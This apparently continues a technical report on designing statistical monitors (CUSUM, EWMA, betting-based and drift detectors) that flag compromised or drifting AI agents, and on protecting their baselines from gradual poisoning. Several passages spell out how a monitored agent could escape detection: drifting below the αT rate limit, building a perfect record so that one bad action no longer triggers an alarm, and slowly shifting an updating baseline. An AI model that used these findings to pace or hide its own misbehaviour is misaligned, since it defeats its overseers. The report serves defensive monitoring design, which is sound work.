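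Both kinds of chart need to be tuned to the size of change they should detect. For a CUSUM, the best k is half the shift to be detected, in standard deviations. For an EWMA with a no-change ARL of 500, Lucas and Saccucci give a best α of about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one, 0.36 for two and 0.7 for three. Published trust scores often use an α near 0.10, which suits detecting small changes. They are slow to detect a sudden compromise mostly because they have to fall so far to reach the permission threshold. The same EMA catches the sudden compromise in two actions instead of five when its alarm is set at 0.831.

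### What "optimal" means

Papers on detection often describe the CUSUM as optimal, and a designer should know what problem it solves. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, set up the standard version. Let ν be the first action after the change and T the action on which the detector alarms. Lorden's measure of delay is

sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | x_1, …, x_(ν−1)]

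The expectation is the average delay, given everything that happened before the change. The two suprema give the worst case over the time of the change and the history before it. The best detector minimizes this worst-case delay among all detectors whose no-change ARL is at least some required value. Lorden proved that the CUSUM approaches this optimum as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for any required ARL.

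This criterion suits security because an attacker may well strike at the worst moment for the detector. For the CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero. The CUSUM delays in the table are for a sum that starts at zero, so they are worst-case figures.

The CUSUM optimality theorem assumes that observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change, and that they follow another known distribution from then on. Pollak states these assumptions for a closely related problem in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*. The optimal CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios between the two distributions. For a normal mean that shifts by d standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is d(y − d/2), which gives the rule k = d/2. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 is therefore optimal for a sudden, permanent fall of exactly one standard deviation. The theorem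 does not cover a fall of unknown size, a drift, or an agent that misbehaves for six actions and then stops.

Average delay may also be the wrong thing to minimise. If a compromised agent can delete a database in one action, an alarm on the tenth action is hardly better than one on the fiftieth. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) studies how to maximise the probability of detection within a fixed window after the change. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) proves that when the window is a single observation, the Shewhart rule applied to the likelihood ratio is the best detector under a given limit on false alarms. The Shewhart rule, the simplest one, is therefore the right choice when a single action can complete the harm, although any alarm that needs evidence from that action comes after it.

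*Sequential Change Detection Revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) traces much of the disagreement between criteria for judging detectors to how they treat the time of the change. A random hardware fault occurs independently of the detector's state, but an attacker who can see the published score may wait until it is favourable. It therefore makes sense to judge detectors of compromise by their worst-case delay and detectors of faults by their average delay.

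### The CUSUM in the running example

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sudden compromise adds about 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 to the sum on each action. That leaves the sum just below the threshold after the first bad action and near 9 after the second, so the alarm usually comes on the second. Even when the sum starts from zero, noise pushes it past the threshold on the first action 31% of the time, so the average in the table is 1.69.

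In the slow drift, the mean deviation after t actions is 0.01t. Ignoring noise, the sum stays at zero until this exceeds 0.5, at action 50. From there it grows as the square of the elapsed time. If m is the drift per action in standard deviations, the alarm comes after

k/m + √(2h/m)

actions, or about 82 here, when the agent's mean evidence is still 0.82. The total shortfall below 0.90, the previous section's measure of harm, is 3.4 by then, compared with 21.9 when the published score reaches 0.70 at about action 209.

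Noise makes the alarm come earlier, at roughly action 60 on average, because ordinary poor readings raise the sum before the drift could do so alone.

At a tenth of this drift rate (0.0001 of evidence per action), the formula puts the alarm after 600 actions, when the mean has fallen by 0.06. At ten times this drift rate (0.01 per action), the alarm comes after 15 actions, when the mean has fallen by 0.15. Slower drift therefore triggers the alarm at a smaller decline but does more total harm by then, about 18 in the slow case and 1.2 in the fast one.

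All these figures depend on a mean, a standard deviation and a distribution that designers have to estimate in practice. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the example of an EWMA chart calibrated on 100 normal observations. With known values, a limit of 2.94 standard deviations gives a no-change ARL of 465. With estimated values, the limit has to rise to 3.38 for a 90% chance of reaching that ARL.

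The shape of the distribution can matter more. Under the beta distribution from the report's first section, which has a longer tail of bad readings, 1.7% of a normal agent's actions fall below 0.60. A Shewhart rule with a limit of 3 would then raise a false alarm every 59 actions instead of every 740. To reduce false alarms to one in 930 actions, the limit would have to move to evidence of about 0.41. That is close to the compromised agent's mean of 0.40, so the rule would miss nearly half of the compromised actions. The long tail affects the CUSUM less because the CUSUM adds up many readings. By a rough calculation, h has to rise from 5 to about 7, and the alarm still comes about two actions into the sudden compromise and 87 into the drift. For skewed evidence, the CUSUM may therefore match the Shewhart rule even on large falls.

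### Inertia

An EWMA has no floor, so good conduct can move it to the good side of its target, and it then has further to move before it signals a fall. Quality engineers call this inertia. Lucas and Saccucci measured it for an EWMA with α = 0.133 and a no-change ARL of 465. The chart took an average of 4.0 observations to detect a shift of two standard deviations in ordinary circumstances, and 6.3 if the EWMA was at its opposite limit when the shift began. For a shift of five standard deviations, the figures were 1.7 and 2.7.

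They considered the worst case highly unlikely, which is reasonable for a factory. But an attacker who controls an agent can cause the worst case by making the agent behave very well beforehand.

A 2004 dissertation from Virginia Tech, *The Monitoring of Linear Profiles and the Inertial Properties of Control Charts* (2004), proposed a simple measure of the problem, called signal resistance. It is the largest single deviation, in standard deviations, that does not cause an immediate alarm. For an EWMA chart with a limit of L it equals

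(L√(α/(2 − α)) + (1 − α)g) / α

where g is how far the average currently sits on the good side of its target, in standard deviations of the evidence.

In the running example, with α = 0.10 and L = 3, signal resistance is 6.9 when the score is 0.90, so any evidence below about 0.21 sets off the alarm at once. If the agent behaves perfectly until its score reaches 1.00, signal resistance rises to 15.9. No single action can then cause an alarm, because the worst possible evidence, 0, is only nine standard deviations below the mean. The same is true whenever the score is above about 0.924, which happens by chance about 15% of the time in normal operation.

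The signal resistance of a CUSUM is h + k − S, where S is the current sum. It cannot exceed h + k, which is 5.5 with the usual settings, however good the agent's record. But a CUSUM tuned to very small changes has a large h, so it has the same weakness as the EWMA. With k = 0.2 and h = 12, its signal resistance is 12.2 when S is zero, and no single action could trigger it.

The usual remedy is to add a Shewhart limit, so that the chart raises an alarm if either the accumulated statistic or the latest observation is extreme. The Virginia Tech dissertation supports this for EWMA charts, especially those with a small α, and the same advice holds for a CUSUM designed for small shifts. The limit should be wider than a stand-alone Shewhart limit so that it adds few false alarms. Lucas and Saccucci suggest 4.0 to 4.5 standard deviations for an EWMA with a no-change ARL of 500. In the running example,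 these limits correspond to evidence below 0.50 and 0.45, and the wider one still catches about 70% of compromised actions individually. On the skewed beta model, however, normal agents would cross even the wider limit about once in 500 actions, so operators should use the logs to set the limit.

A Shewhart limit is also a poor fit for monitors that sometimes record a false zero. For processes with occasional outliers, Lucas and Saccucci examined a rule that leaves a single observation beyond about four standard deviations out of the average but raises an alarm after two in a row. This would protect an honest agent from one monitoring error, but it would allow one extra harmful action in a sudden compromise. Isolated terrible actions would also have no effect on the chart, so a system that uses the rule needs a separate count of the readings it sets aside. Lucas and Saccucci advise against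 using the rule routinely, because frequent outliers are a sign that something needs repair.

### Smoothing less after large errors

Capizzi and Masarotto proposed another remedy in 2003, an adaptive EWMA that smooths small errors heavily and large errors hardly at all. *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) describes it as an EWMA whose smoothing weight grows with the error e_t = x_t − s_(t−1). One common version is

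s_t = s_(t−1) + φ(e_t)

where φ(e) = αe if the error is no larger than a cut-off c. For larger errors, φ(e) = e − (1 − α)c when the error is positive and e + (1 − α)c when it is negative. As *An Adaptive Multivariate Functional EWMA Control Chart* (2024) explains for a more general version, such a chart should act like an ordinary EWMA when errors are small and like a Shewhart chart when they are large.

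This is the reverse of a rate limit, which passes small errors in full and cuts off large ones.

In the running example, with α = 0.10 and c = 0.30, the first action of the sudden compromise has an error of −0.50 and lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.67. An ordinary EMA would have lowered it only to 0.85. Normal readings are still fully smoothed because they rarely differ from the score by more than 0.30.

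The same property makes the adaptive EWMA unsuitable as a published trust score unless the monitor is very reliable. A false zero drops an honest agent's score from 0.90 to 0.27, and the score stays below 0.70 until the agent's fourth good action. The adaptive EWMA works better as an unpublished detector, where an alarm can lead to a second look at the evidence.

Sparks proposed an adaptive CUSUM that estimates the current size of the shift with an EWMA and adjusts k to match. In *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes*, Abeygunawardana (2007) found that several fixed CUSUMs run together were slightly more sensitive than the adaptive one and much easier to design.

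### Charts designed for drift

A CUSUM or an EWMA assumes that the mean jumps to a new level and stays there. A likelihood-ratio chart can instead look for the pattern a drift would leave. After each action it considers every possible starting point j, fits the best change that began there, and measures how much better this explains the data than no change does. For a jump of unknown size, the statistic is

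max over j of (y_(j+1) + … + y_t)² / (2(t − j))

For a linear trend of unknown slope, later observations get more weight, because a drift has moved them further:

max over j of (Σ(i − j)y_i)² / (2Σ(i − j)²)

with both sums running from i = j + 1 to t. To detect falls only, the chart ignores starting points for which the sum of deviations is negative.

Statisticians have used linear trends to compare the two likelihood-ratio charts with an EWMA, a CUSUM and a generalised EWMA. The generalised EWMA runs averages with many values of α at once. When the no-change ARL is very long, the trend-based chart has the best overall performance of the five. It is still a good choice at practical false alarm rates, but the generalised EWMA also protects well against both fast and slow drifts, without assuming a trend.

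The running example suggests that a trend-based chart detects slow drift only slightly sooner than the alternatives. Ignoring noise, the trend-based chart would detect the drift after about 75 actions and the jump-based chart after about 78, both with an alarm threshold of 7. The jump-based chart does nearly as well because its starting point is fitted to the data, and treating the last two thirds of the drift as a jump keeps 89% of the signal. The plain CUSUM needs 82 actions on the same noise-free calculation.

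Likelihood-ratio charts have to store past observations and test many starting points after every action, while a CUSUM stores only one number. Their main advantage is not needing a guess about the size or speed of the change. This may justify the extra storage and computation when drift speeds are unknown and computing power is plentiful. When one drift rate is expected, a CUSUM with a well-chosen k is almost as good.

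### Running several detectors together

Running several CUSUMs with different values of k, plus a Shewhart rule, gives much of the same flexibility. Abeygunawardana designed such a scheme to detect any shift of 0.4 standard deviations or more. The table uses that scheme's alarm limits, and its delays are calculated by applying those limits to the running example, ignoring noise.

| Detector | Alarm limit | Actions to detect the sudden compromise | Actions to detect the slow drift |
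|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.2 | 11.97 | 3 | 69 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.3 | 8.89 | 2 | 72 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 5.88 | 2 | 84 |
| CUSUM, k = 1.0 | 3.07 | 1 | 125 |
| Shewhart rule | 3.32 | 1 | 333 |

The system alarms when any detector does, so the combination takes 1 action for the sudden compromise and 69 for the drift. (With noise, the Shewhart rule's average for the drift is about 120 actions, since an unlucky reading crosses the limit long before the mean does.)

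Running several detectors together also raises the false alarm rate. If the detectors alarmed independently, their false alarm rates would add, so two detectors with a no-change ARL of 1,000 each would have a joint ARL of 500. Detectors that use the same evidence often give the same false alarm, so their actual joint ARL is higher. In Abeygunawardana's simulations, a CUSUM and a Shewhart rule with ARLs of 1,000 each had a joint ARL of 510. Adding a second CUSUM lowered it to 384, compared with 333 if the three had been independent. The five detectors in the table, with an ARL of about 1,115 each, had a joint ARL of 370, compared with 223 if they had been independent.

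Dividing the false alarm budget equally and ignoring the overlap therefore keeps the joint rate within the budget but leaves some of it unused. Replaying records of normal behaviour through all the detectors together gives their actual joint false alarm rate. The simulations also showed little change in the joint ARL beyond five detectors, and Abeygunawardana considers two or three CUSUMs with a Shewhart rule enough where simplicity matters.

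A joint ARL of 370 would produce about 270 false alarms a day in the first section's fleet, whose 500 agents perform 100,000 actions daily. That is too many. Cutting the number to ten requires making each detector's ARL about 27 times as long. For the CUSUM with k = 0.5, that means raising h by about 3.3, to 9.2. The sudden compromise then takes three actions to detect instead of two, and the drift takes 93 instead of 84. False alarms fall exponentially as h rises, while the delay grows slowly, so a strict limit on false alarms is practical if the evidence is close to normal and independent.

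Two further uses of the budget may be worthwhile. One is a CUSUM for the spread of the evidence, which would notice an agent that had become erratic without getting worse on average. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a method that runs the CUSUM on

v_t = (√|y_t| − 0.822) / 0.349

With k = 0.25 and h = 6, a CUSUM for standard deviation detects a 32% increase after 34 observations on average, compared with 158 for a Shewhart chart with the same no-change average run length (ARL) of 250. A change in the mean can also trigger it, so an investigator should read it alongside the ordinary CUSUM.

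The other is a head start. When an agent returns to work after an alarm and an attempted repair, its CUSUM can begin at h/2 instead of zero. If the repair has failed and the agent is still one standard deviation below normal, the average detection delay falls from 10.4 actions to 6.4. The no-change ARL falls only from 465 to 430.

### Short and long windows: Google's error-budget alerts

Google's site reliability engineers recommend a combination of detectors that needs no statistical model. A service with a target of 99.9% successful requests can fail 0.1% of requests over 30 days, which is its error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the rate that would use up this budget in exactly 30 days. Google suggests measuring the burn rate over three long windows, each paired with a short one.

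| Long window | Short window | Burn rate that triggers the alert | Share of the budget used by then | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page an engineer |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Open a ticket |

An alert fires only when both a long and a short window exceed the burn-rate threshold. The long window filters out problems that haven't done enough damage to matter, and the short one stops the alert soon after the problem ends.

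If every request starts to fail, the one-hour window passes its limit after about 52 seconds. An error rate that creeps up to twice the permitted level never triggers a page, but it opens a ticket within a few days. An error rate just below the permitted level raises no alert, by design, because the service's owners have already accepted that much failure. The limits are based on the target, not on recent behaviour, so drift can't move them.

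A trust system could use the same idea with windows counted in actions. In the running example, a fast alert might fire when the mean over the last 20 actions is below 0.82, and a slow alert when the mean over the last 200 is below 0.88. On the normal model, each would give a false alarm at most about once in 10,000 actions. The fast alert detects the sudden compromise in four actions. The slow alert takes 100 actions to catch a lasting fall to 0.86, which the fast alert would normally miss. Either would catch the slow drift at about action 90.

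CUSUMs with similar false alarm rates are somewhat faster than windows, as the earlier comparison of windows and EWMAs suggests, but a window rule such as "the average over the last 200 actions was below 0.88" is easy to explain to an agent's owner. Measuring windows in hours would be a mistake for most agents. If an agent performs eight actions an hour, a single failure gives it an error rate of 12.5% for that hour, which is a burn rate of 125 on Google's settings.

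### Anytime-valid monitoring

The run lengths above depend on a model of normal evidence, and the beta distribution example showed that they can be far off when that model is wrong. Anytime-valid methods guarantee a limit on false alarms under much weaker assumptions, however often someone checks the results. An ordinary significance test repeated after every action would eventually raise a false alarm about almost any agent.

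One way to build such a monitor is to imagine betting against the claim that the agent's mean evidence is at least 0.90. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each action multiplies it by

1 + λ(0.90 − x_t)

where λ, between 0 and 10, sets the size of the bet. (A larger λ could make the money negative after perfect evidence.) If the claim is true, the factor averages no more than 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then says that the money ever reaches 1,000 with probability at most 1 in 1,000. The evidence doesn't need to be normal or even independent. It only has to have a mean of at least 0.90 on every action, given what came before.

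This bet has severe inertia over long periods because the bettor steadily loses money while the agent is honest. With λ = 4 and the beta model, 1,000 normal actions would shrink the money so much that an alarm would come about 60 actions after a sudden compromise.

The remedy is the CUSUM's floor. Whenever the money is below 1, the bettor starts the next bet with 1 again:

M_t = max(1, M_(t−1)) · (1 + λ(0.90 − x_t))

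With the restarts, a false alarm will happen eventually, but an alarm threshold of 1,000 ensures a no-change ARL of at least 1,000, still without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

With λ = 4, a lasting fall of half a standard deviation takes 50 to 60 actions to detect, not much slower than a CUSUM that relies on the normal model. The sudden compromise multiplies the money by about 3 per action, so detecting it takes seven actions, compared with two for the CUSUM. Larger bets shorten this, but even with λ = 10, the worst possible evidence, 0, multiplies the money by only 10. If the money starts at 1, an alarm therefore takes at least three such actions.

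A better betting strategy cannot remove this limitation. An agent whose evidence is 1 on 90% of actions and 0 on the rest also has a mean of 0.90, and its probability of producing three zeros in a row is exactly 1 in 1,000. A monitor that assumes only the mean must treat this agent as normal. For the monitor to react to the first terrible action, the designer has to add information on how rare such actions are in normal operation.

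If honest agents average 0.87 for a while on difficult tasks, the claimed mean of 0.90 is wrong for them and the guarantee no longer holds. Lowering the reference value to 0.85 restores the guarantee, but the monitor then cannot reliably detect a decline that stops above 0.85. An anytime-valid monitor with a cautious reference value is a good slow detector to use alongside a Shewhart limit or CUSUM for sudden falls, provided the false alarm budget covers both detectors.

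## Choosing a baseline that does not learn the attack

The detectors in the previous section compared evidence with a known, fixed mean of 0.90. In a real system, someone has to estimate that mean, and the estimate goes out of date when an agent gets new tools or harder tasks. Many systems therefore update the baseline from recent evidence. This saves work, but it also gives the agent some control over the baseline it is judged against.

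### How much drift an updating baseline tolerates

Suppose the baseline is an EMA of the agent's own evidence, and the detector raises an alarm when new evidence is more than a tolerance T below it. Let the evidence fall by m per action, and let g be the gap between the baseline and the next piece of evidence. After each comparison the baseline closes a fraction α of the gap, and then the evidence falls by another m. The next gap is therefore

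(1 − α)g + m

The gap stops growing when it reaches m/α. An alarm needs a gap above T, so a steady drift of up to

m = αT

never causes one, ignoring noise, however far the drift goes.

With T = 0.30, which is three standard deviations in the running example, the limit is 0.03 per action for α = 0.10 and 0.006 for α = 0.02. At those speeds, the agent's evidence falls from 0.90 to 0, the worst possible value, in 30 and 150 actions respectively. The running example's slow drift of 0.001 per action is far below both limits and opens a gap of only 0.01 for α = 0.10 or 0.05 for α = 0.02.

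Noise makes this limit inexact. If an agent with ordinary variation drifted at exactly αT, about half of its readings would be more than T below the baseline, and the alarm would soon go off. But noise barely helps detect the slow drift. With α = 0.10, the drift raises the chance of an alarm on each action from about 1 in 580 to 1 in 430. An attacker may also behave more evenly than an honest agent, so a designer should treat αT as the bound.

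A CUSUM that measures deviations from the same baseline also misses slow drift, with its allowance, k, setting the limit instead of T. Apart from noise, it rises only if the gap, m/α, is larger than k standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and α = 0.10, it misses any drift slower than 0.005 per action, which is five times the speed of the slow drift.

A simple repair is to store the baseline's original value and raise an alarm when the baseline has moved too far from it. The result is an EWMA chart with a fixed centre, which detects the slow drift after about 78 actions, as calculated earlier.

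A baseline that keeps updating absorbs sudden, lasting falls as well as slow drifts. If the agent's mean drops by one standard deviation and stays there, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline takes about 10 actions to detect it. If the baseline updates at α = 0.10, the sum peaks at about 1.7 (ignoring noise), well below the alarm threshold of 5. In the sudden compromise, the first five bad actions score more than 0.30 below the baseline and raise alarms. By the sixth, the baseline has fallen so far that the alarms stop, although the agent is still compromised.

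A common precaution is to update the baseline only with evidence that did not cause an alarm. This keeps the baseline from learning a sudden compromise but not a slow drift, because each step of the drift is too small to cause an alarm. An honest agent whose work changes abruptly can also stay in alarm until someone resets its baseline.

### Capping the baseline's movement

A rate limit on the baseline gives better protection. Let the baseline b move by at most r per action:

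b_t = b_(t−1) + max(−r, min(r, α(x_t − b_(t−1))))

When the drift per action, m, is greater than r, the gap now grows by about m − r per action and passes T after roughly T/(m − r) actions. The fastest drift the baseline can follow indefinitely is the smaller of r and αT. The same kind of cap was a weakness earlier, because it kept a compromised agent's published score high for 20 actions, but it is useful in a baseline because it keeps the standard from falling as fast as the agent's behaviour gets worse.

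With r = 0.0002, the tolerated drift falls from 0.03 per action to 0.0002. Evidence can't go below 0, so a drift of up to 0.0003 could also take the evidence all the way to 0 before the gap reached 0.30. The slow drift opens a gap of 0.30 after 375 actions, compared with 300 for a baseline that never moves. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 is much faster than this single-reading rule. It catches the slow drift after about 98 actions with the capped baseline and 82 with the fixed one, so the cap delays detection by 16 actions.

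These figures ignore noise, which slows a capped baseline further, just as it slows a capped score. If the evidence is normally distributed and drifts at half the speed of the cap, the baseline still trails it by about 0.067, which is enough to make the CUSUM rise.

One way to choose r is to divide how far people will let the baseline move between reviews by the number of actions between reviews. If they review it every 1,000 actions and will let it move by 0.05, r should be 0.00005.

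### What each baseline does with legitimate change

If readings drift steadily by m per reading, the baseline from a rolling window of N readings trails the next reading by m(N + 1)/2. With an alarm threshold of T, drift slower than 2T/(N + 1) per reading does not trigger the alarm. An EMA with α = 2/(N + 1) has the same limit.

A lagged window leaves out the most recent L readings and averages the N before them, which increases the gap to m(L + (N + 1)/2). For the first L actions after a change begins, the baseline contains only earlier evidence, so the detector works as well as it would with a frozen baseline. After that, the new behaviour starts to count as normal. The lag should therefore be longer than the detection time plus the staff response time.

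The table compares these options for T = 0.30. The last column shows how many actions the baseline takes to come within 0.01 of the new level after an honest agent's mean falls by 0.10 because its work has become harder.

| Baseline | Fastest drift it follows without an alarm | Gap after 500 actions of the slow drift | Actions to accept the harder work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, α = 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 22 |
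| EMA, α = 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 114 |
| Window, N = 50 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 45 |
| Lagged window, N = 50, L = 200 | 0.0013 | 0.23 | 245 |
| Capped, r = 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.40 | 450 |
| Frozen | None, once the total fall exceeds 0.30 | 0.50 | Never |

*All figures ignore noise. With noise, the capped baseline needs about 1,500 actions to accept the harder work.*

The baselines that resist the drift best are also the slowest to accept legitimate change. This tradeoff is unavoidable when the evidence is the only input, because an honest decline of 0.001 per action and a malicious one produce the same numbers. To tell them apart, a system needs information from elsewhere, such as a record that someone assigned the agent a new task.

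A frozen baseline is the strictest option and the most likely to irritate users. After the change to harder work, a CUSUM would raise an alarm about once every 10 actions until someone stepped in. Staff may respond by raising the alarm threshold or resetting the baseline without asking why the evidence fell, which in effect approves the new behaviour.

Formal approval makes that decision explicit. The baseline stays frozen while the system prepares a replacement, which takes effect only after a person or an independent check accepts it. Malware detection works in a similar way. *Trident* (2026) explains that malware classifiers trained at a fixed time get worse as malware changes. The paper describes the main remedy, having experts label new samples before each retraining, as effective but costly and slow.

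A baseline can drift even if a reviewer approves every update. A reviewer who compares each candidate baseline only with the one it would replace may accept ten small declines in a row, so the review should include the total change since the first approved baseline. Reviewers also need to see some of the underlying actions, because an average cannot show why an agent's evidence fell.

A system can keep two baselines for each agent. One adapts to recent behaviour, which is the best comparison for detecting sudden changes. The other changes only when someone approves an update, and is used to detect drift. It is useful to display the distance between the two, which shows how far the agent's behaviour has moved since the last approval.

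### Drift detectors from machine learning

Machine learning engineers have tools for this problem, which they call concept drift. The data change after training, and the model's predictions get worse. Most of these tools are used to decide when to retrain a model, but in a security system their signals need a different response.

*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) names two classic methods. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) monitors a model's error rate, and the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) monitors the spacing between its errors.

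DDM tracks the error rate p over all n observations since it started, and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. It warns when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and signals drift at three.

If DDM counts any action with evidence below 0.70 as an error, the normal error rate in the running example is 2.3%. By a rough calculation, DDM then signals about 130 actions into the slow drift if the agent has a history of 1,000 normal actions, and about 190 actions in if it has a history of 10,000, because a longer good record dilutes the recent errors. This is a drawback in a system meant to catch agents that first build up trust.

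EDDM tracks the average number of observations between errors and signals a change when that average falls well below its highest value so far. It is meant for gradual change, in which errors move closer together before the overall error rate has risen much. It usually starts only after 30 errors. The agent in the running example makes an error about every 44 actions, so EDDM would provide no protection for roughly the first 1,300 actions.

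Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) works with any bounded number, including evidence. It keeps a window of recent readings, splits it at many different points, and compares the means of the older and newer parts. If the means differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change, so the designer doesn't have to choose its length. For the slow drift, with 1,000 normal actions in the window and a typical sensitivity setting (0.002), ADWIN would first drop older readings after very roughly 160 to 200 actions. The CUSUM needs about 82 actions, but it must be given the normal mean.

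When DDM or ADWIN detects a change, it discards the old data and starts again from the new. This is sensible for a model that needs retraining on current data, but in a trust system it makes the drifted behaviour the new baseline as soon as the drift is detected, and any further drift is measured against it. Designers who use these tools should treat each detection as an alarm that someone must resolve, and store the reference data that the detector discards.

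The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, compares two whole distributions. The analyst sorts both sets of observations into the same bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the shares of the current and reference observations in bin i. By convention, a value above 0.1 calls for attention and one above 0.25 counts as a major change. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, the PSI is about d², or slightly less after binning.

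The choice of reference matters more here than the formula. Suppose an agent's mean evidence falls by 0.03, or 0.3 standard deviations, each week. Compared with the previous week, the PSI is always 0.09, just below the level that calls for attention. After ten weeks the mean has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60 without the PSI ever reaching that level. Compared with the first week, the PSI reaches 0.36 after two weeks. Week-to-week reports are popular because they cancel out slow background changes, but they miss drift for the same reason. Showing both comparisons in a report takes almost no extra work.

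### Experiments on gradual poisoning

In security research, poisoning means that an attacker feeds a detector data that change what it treats as normal. Poisoning can be gradual or sudden. Most of the well-known demonstrations involve simple statistical models.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested a detector on a research network with 12 access points. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in normal traffic, and flagged traffic that did not fit them. On clean data, it missed 4% of simulated attacks that flood a target with traffic. It missed 24% after the attacker spent a week adding junk traffic that raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%.

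Slower poisoning was more effective for the amount of traffic added. When the added traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* also reports that gradual attacks need far less junk traffic and only moderately more time. Using more principal components did not help.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaces PCA with a more robust way of estimating normal patterns, so that extreme observations have less influence. This method resisted the poisoning much better than PCA did. Robust estimation helps against attacks that rely on a minority of unusual observations, but it helps less against a drift in which all of an agent's evidence moves together, because the median then moves as far as the mean.

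The most useful theory for a designer is in Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). Their detector stores the average of past observations, called the centroid, and rejects any new observation more than a fixed distance from it. Only accepted observations update the centroid. They calculated how far an attacker who knows the detector's state can shift the centroid, in multiples of that fixed distance.

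If the detector remembers everything, starting from n clean observations, then i attack observations shift the centroid by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

A shift of three tolerances therefore takes at least 19n observations. Such a detector is secure, but it becomes steadily less able to adapt to legitimate change. If its memory instead has a fixed size of n, the shift is i/n, and three tolerances take only 3n observations. One version of the fixed-memory rule is an EMA with α = 1/n, so each observation can shift the average by T/n, which is the same αT limit as before.

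Kloft and Laskov then limited the attacker's share of the data. If a fraction ν of the observations comes from the attacker and the rest stay centred on the original average, the expected shift never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. With a 5% share, the limit is 5.3% of the tolerance. The honest observations keep pulling the average back, and the further it moves, the harder they pull.

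The test combined ten days of web requests recorded at a research institute with 20 types of real attack. According to the formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. For the type that needed the most traffic, a simulated attacker with 14% failed and one with 16% succeeded.

This result does not protect an agent's own baseline, because that agent supplies all of the evidence and ν is therefore 1. It does help when the baseline is pooled across many similar agents. If compromised agents supply 5% of a fleet's evidence, they can lower a pooled baseline with T = 0.30 by at most 0.016. That share depends on the number of actions, not the number of agents, so the system should limit the weight of any busy agent. With a pooled baseline, however, an agent that normally performs better than its peers can decline to their average before anything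 looks wrong.

Kloft and Laskov also recommend switching off updates when the false alarm rate passes a limit, and found 0.5% practical for their data. A rise in false alarms can be a sign of poisoning, because the detector starts to reject honest observations as the centroid shifts. The limit also matters because the bound of ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the detector accepts all honest observations. With a 5% attacker share and a false alarm limit of 0.5%, the bound rises only from 5.3% to 5.8% of the tolerance.

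Keeping the share of attackers small does not protect every system. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues studied network coordinates, which give each computer a position on a virtual map so that the distance between two computers estimates the delay between them. The attackers reported false information in steps small enough for the system's filters to accept. With 5% of the machines malicious, the median error of the estimates was 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours, compared with 11% without attackers. An older attack that used random false reports caused an error of at most 22%, even with more than 10% of machines malicious and no filter in place.

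Chan-Tin and colleagues defeated three defences in this way: a filter for statistical outliers, a filter whose settings came from a group of trusted machines, and a reputation scheme in which other machines vouched for each position. All three accepted small errors without limiting their total.

A 5% share probably did so much damage because honest machines calculate their positions from one another. Once the attackers have displaced some of them, those machines pass on the displacement, and no fixed honest average remains to pull the system back. AI agents that rate each other could have the same problem. Later researchers countered the attack on network coordinates by checking updates against physical laws that the virtual map must obey and that false data cannot change.

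### Do neural networks resist gradual poisoning?

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) initially found that more complex detectors were harder to mislead than those in the early results. It tested autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it, so that a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. The data came from a scaled-down water treatment plant, and the attacks used false sensor readings, such as a low water level reported for a full tank. The detector retrained regularly on new data that had not caused an alarm.

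Kravchik and Shabtai gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, but the attacker still could not poison it into accepting any of ten attacks at full strength. When they weakened the attacks, four went undetected. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them. The fourth had needed no poisoning because the alarm threshold was too high to catch it, and lowering the threshold fixed this. They concluded that the physical relationships between sensors make such detectors hard to manipulate, since a false water level also has to agree with the flow into the tank.

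*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) contradicted this conclusion within the year. It returned to the same plant with a changed set-up and seven simulated attacks. When the detector modelled very short stretches of data, one poisoning method succeeded for all seven attacks, usually with three poisoned samples or fewer. With longer stretches, it still succeeded for six. The results may differ partly because the new study rebuilt the attacks from training data, whereas most of the false readings in the original study were far outside the range of the training data. On artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any attack.

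Kravchik and colleagues also tested defences. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, as we would expect from αT. Modelling longer stretches of data also helped, and reduced overall detection performance by only 2–4%. On artificial data, they ran a short-memory detector alongside a longer-memory one and let either raise an alarm. The attacker needed 62 poisoned samples to get a large attack past the pair, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors separately.

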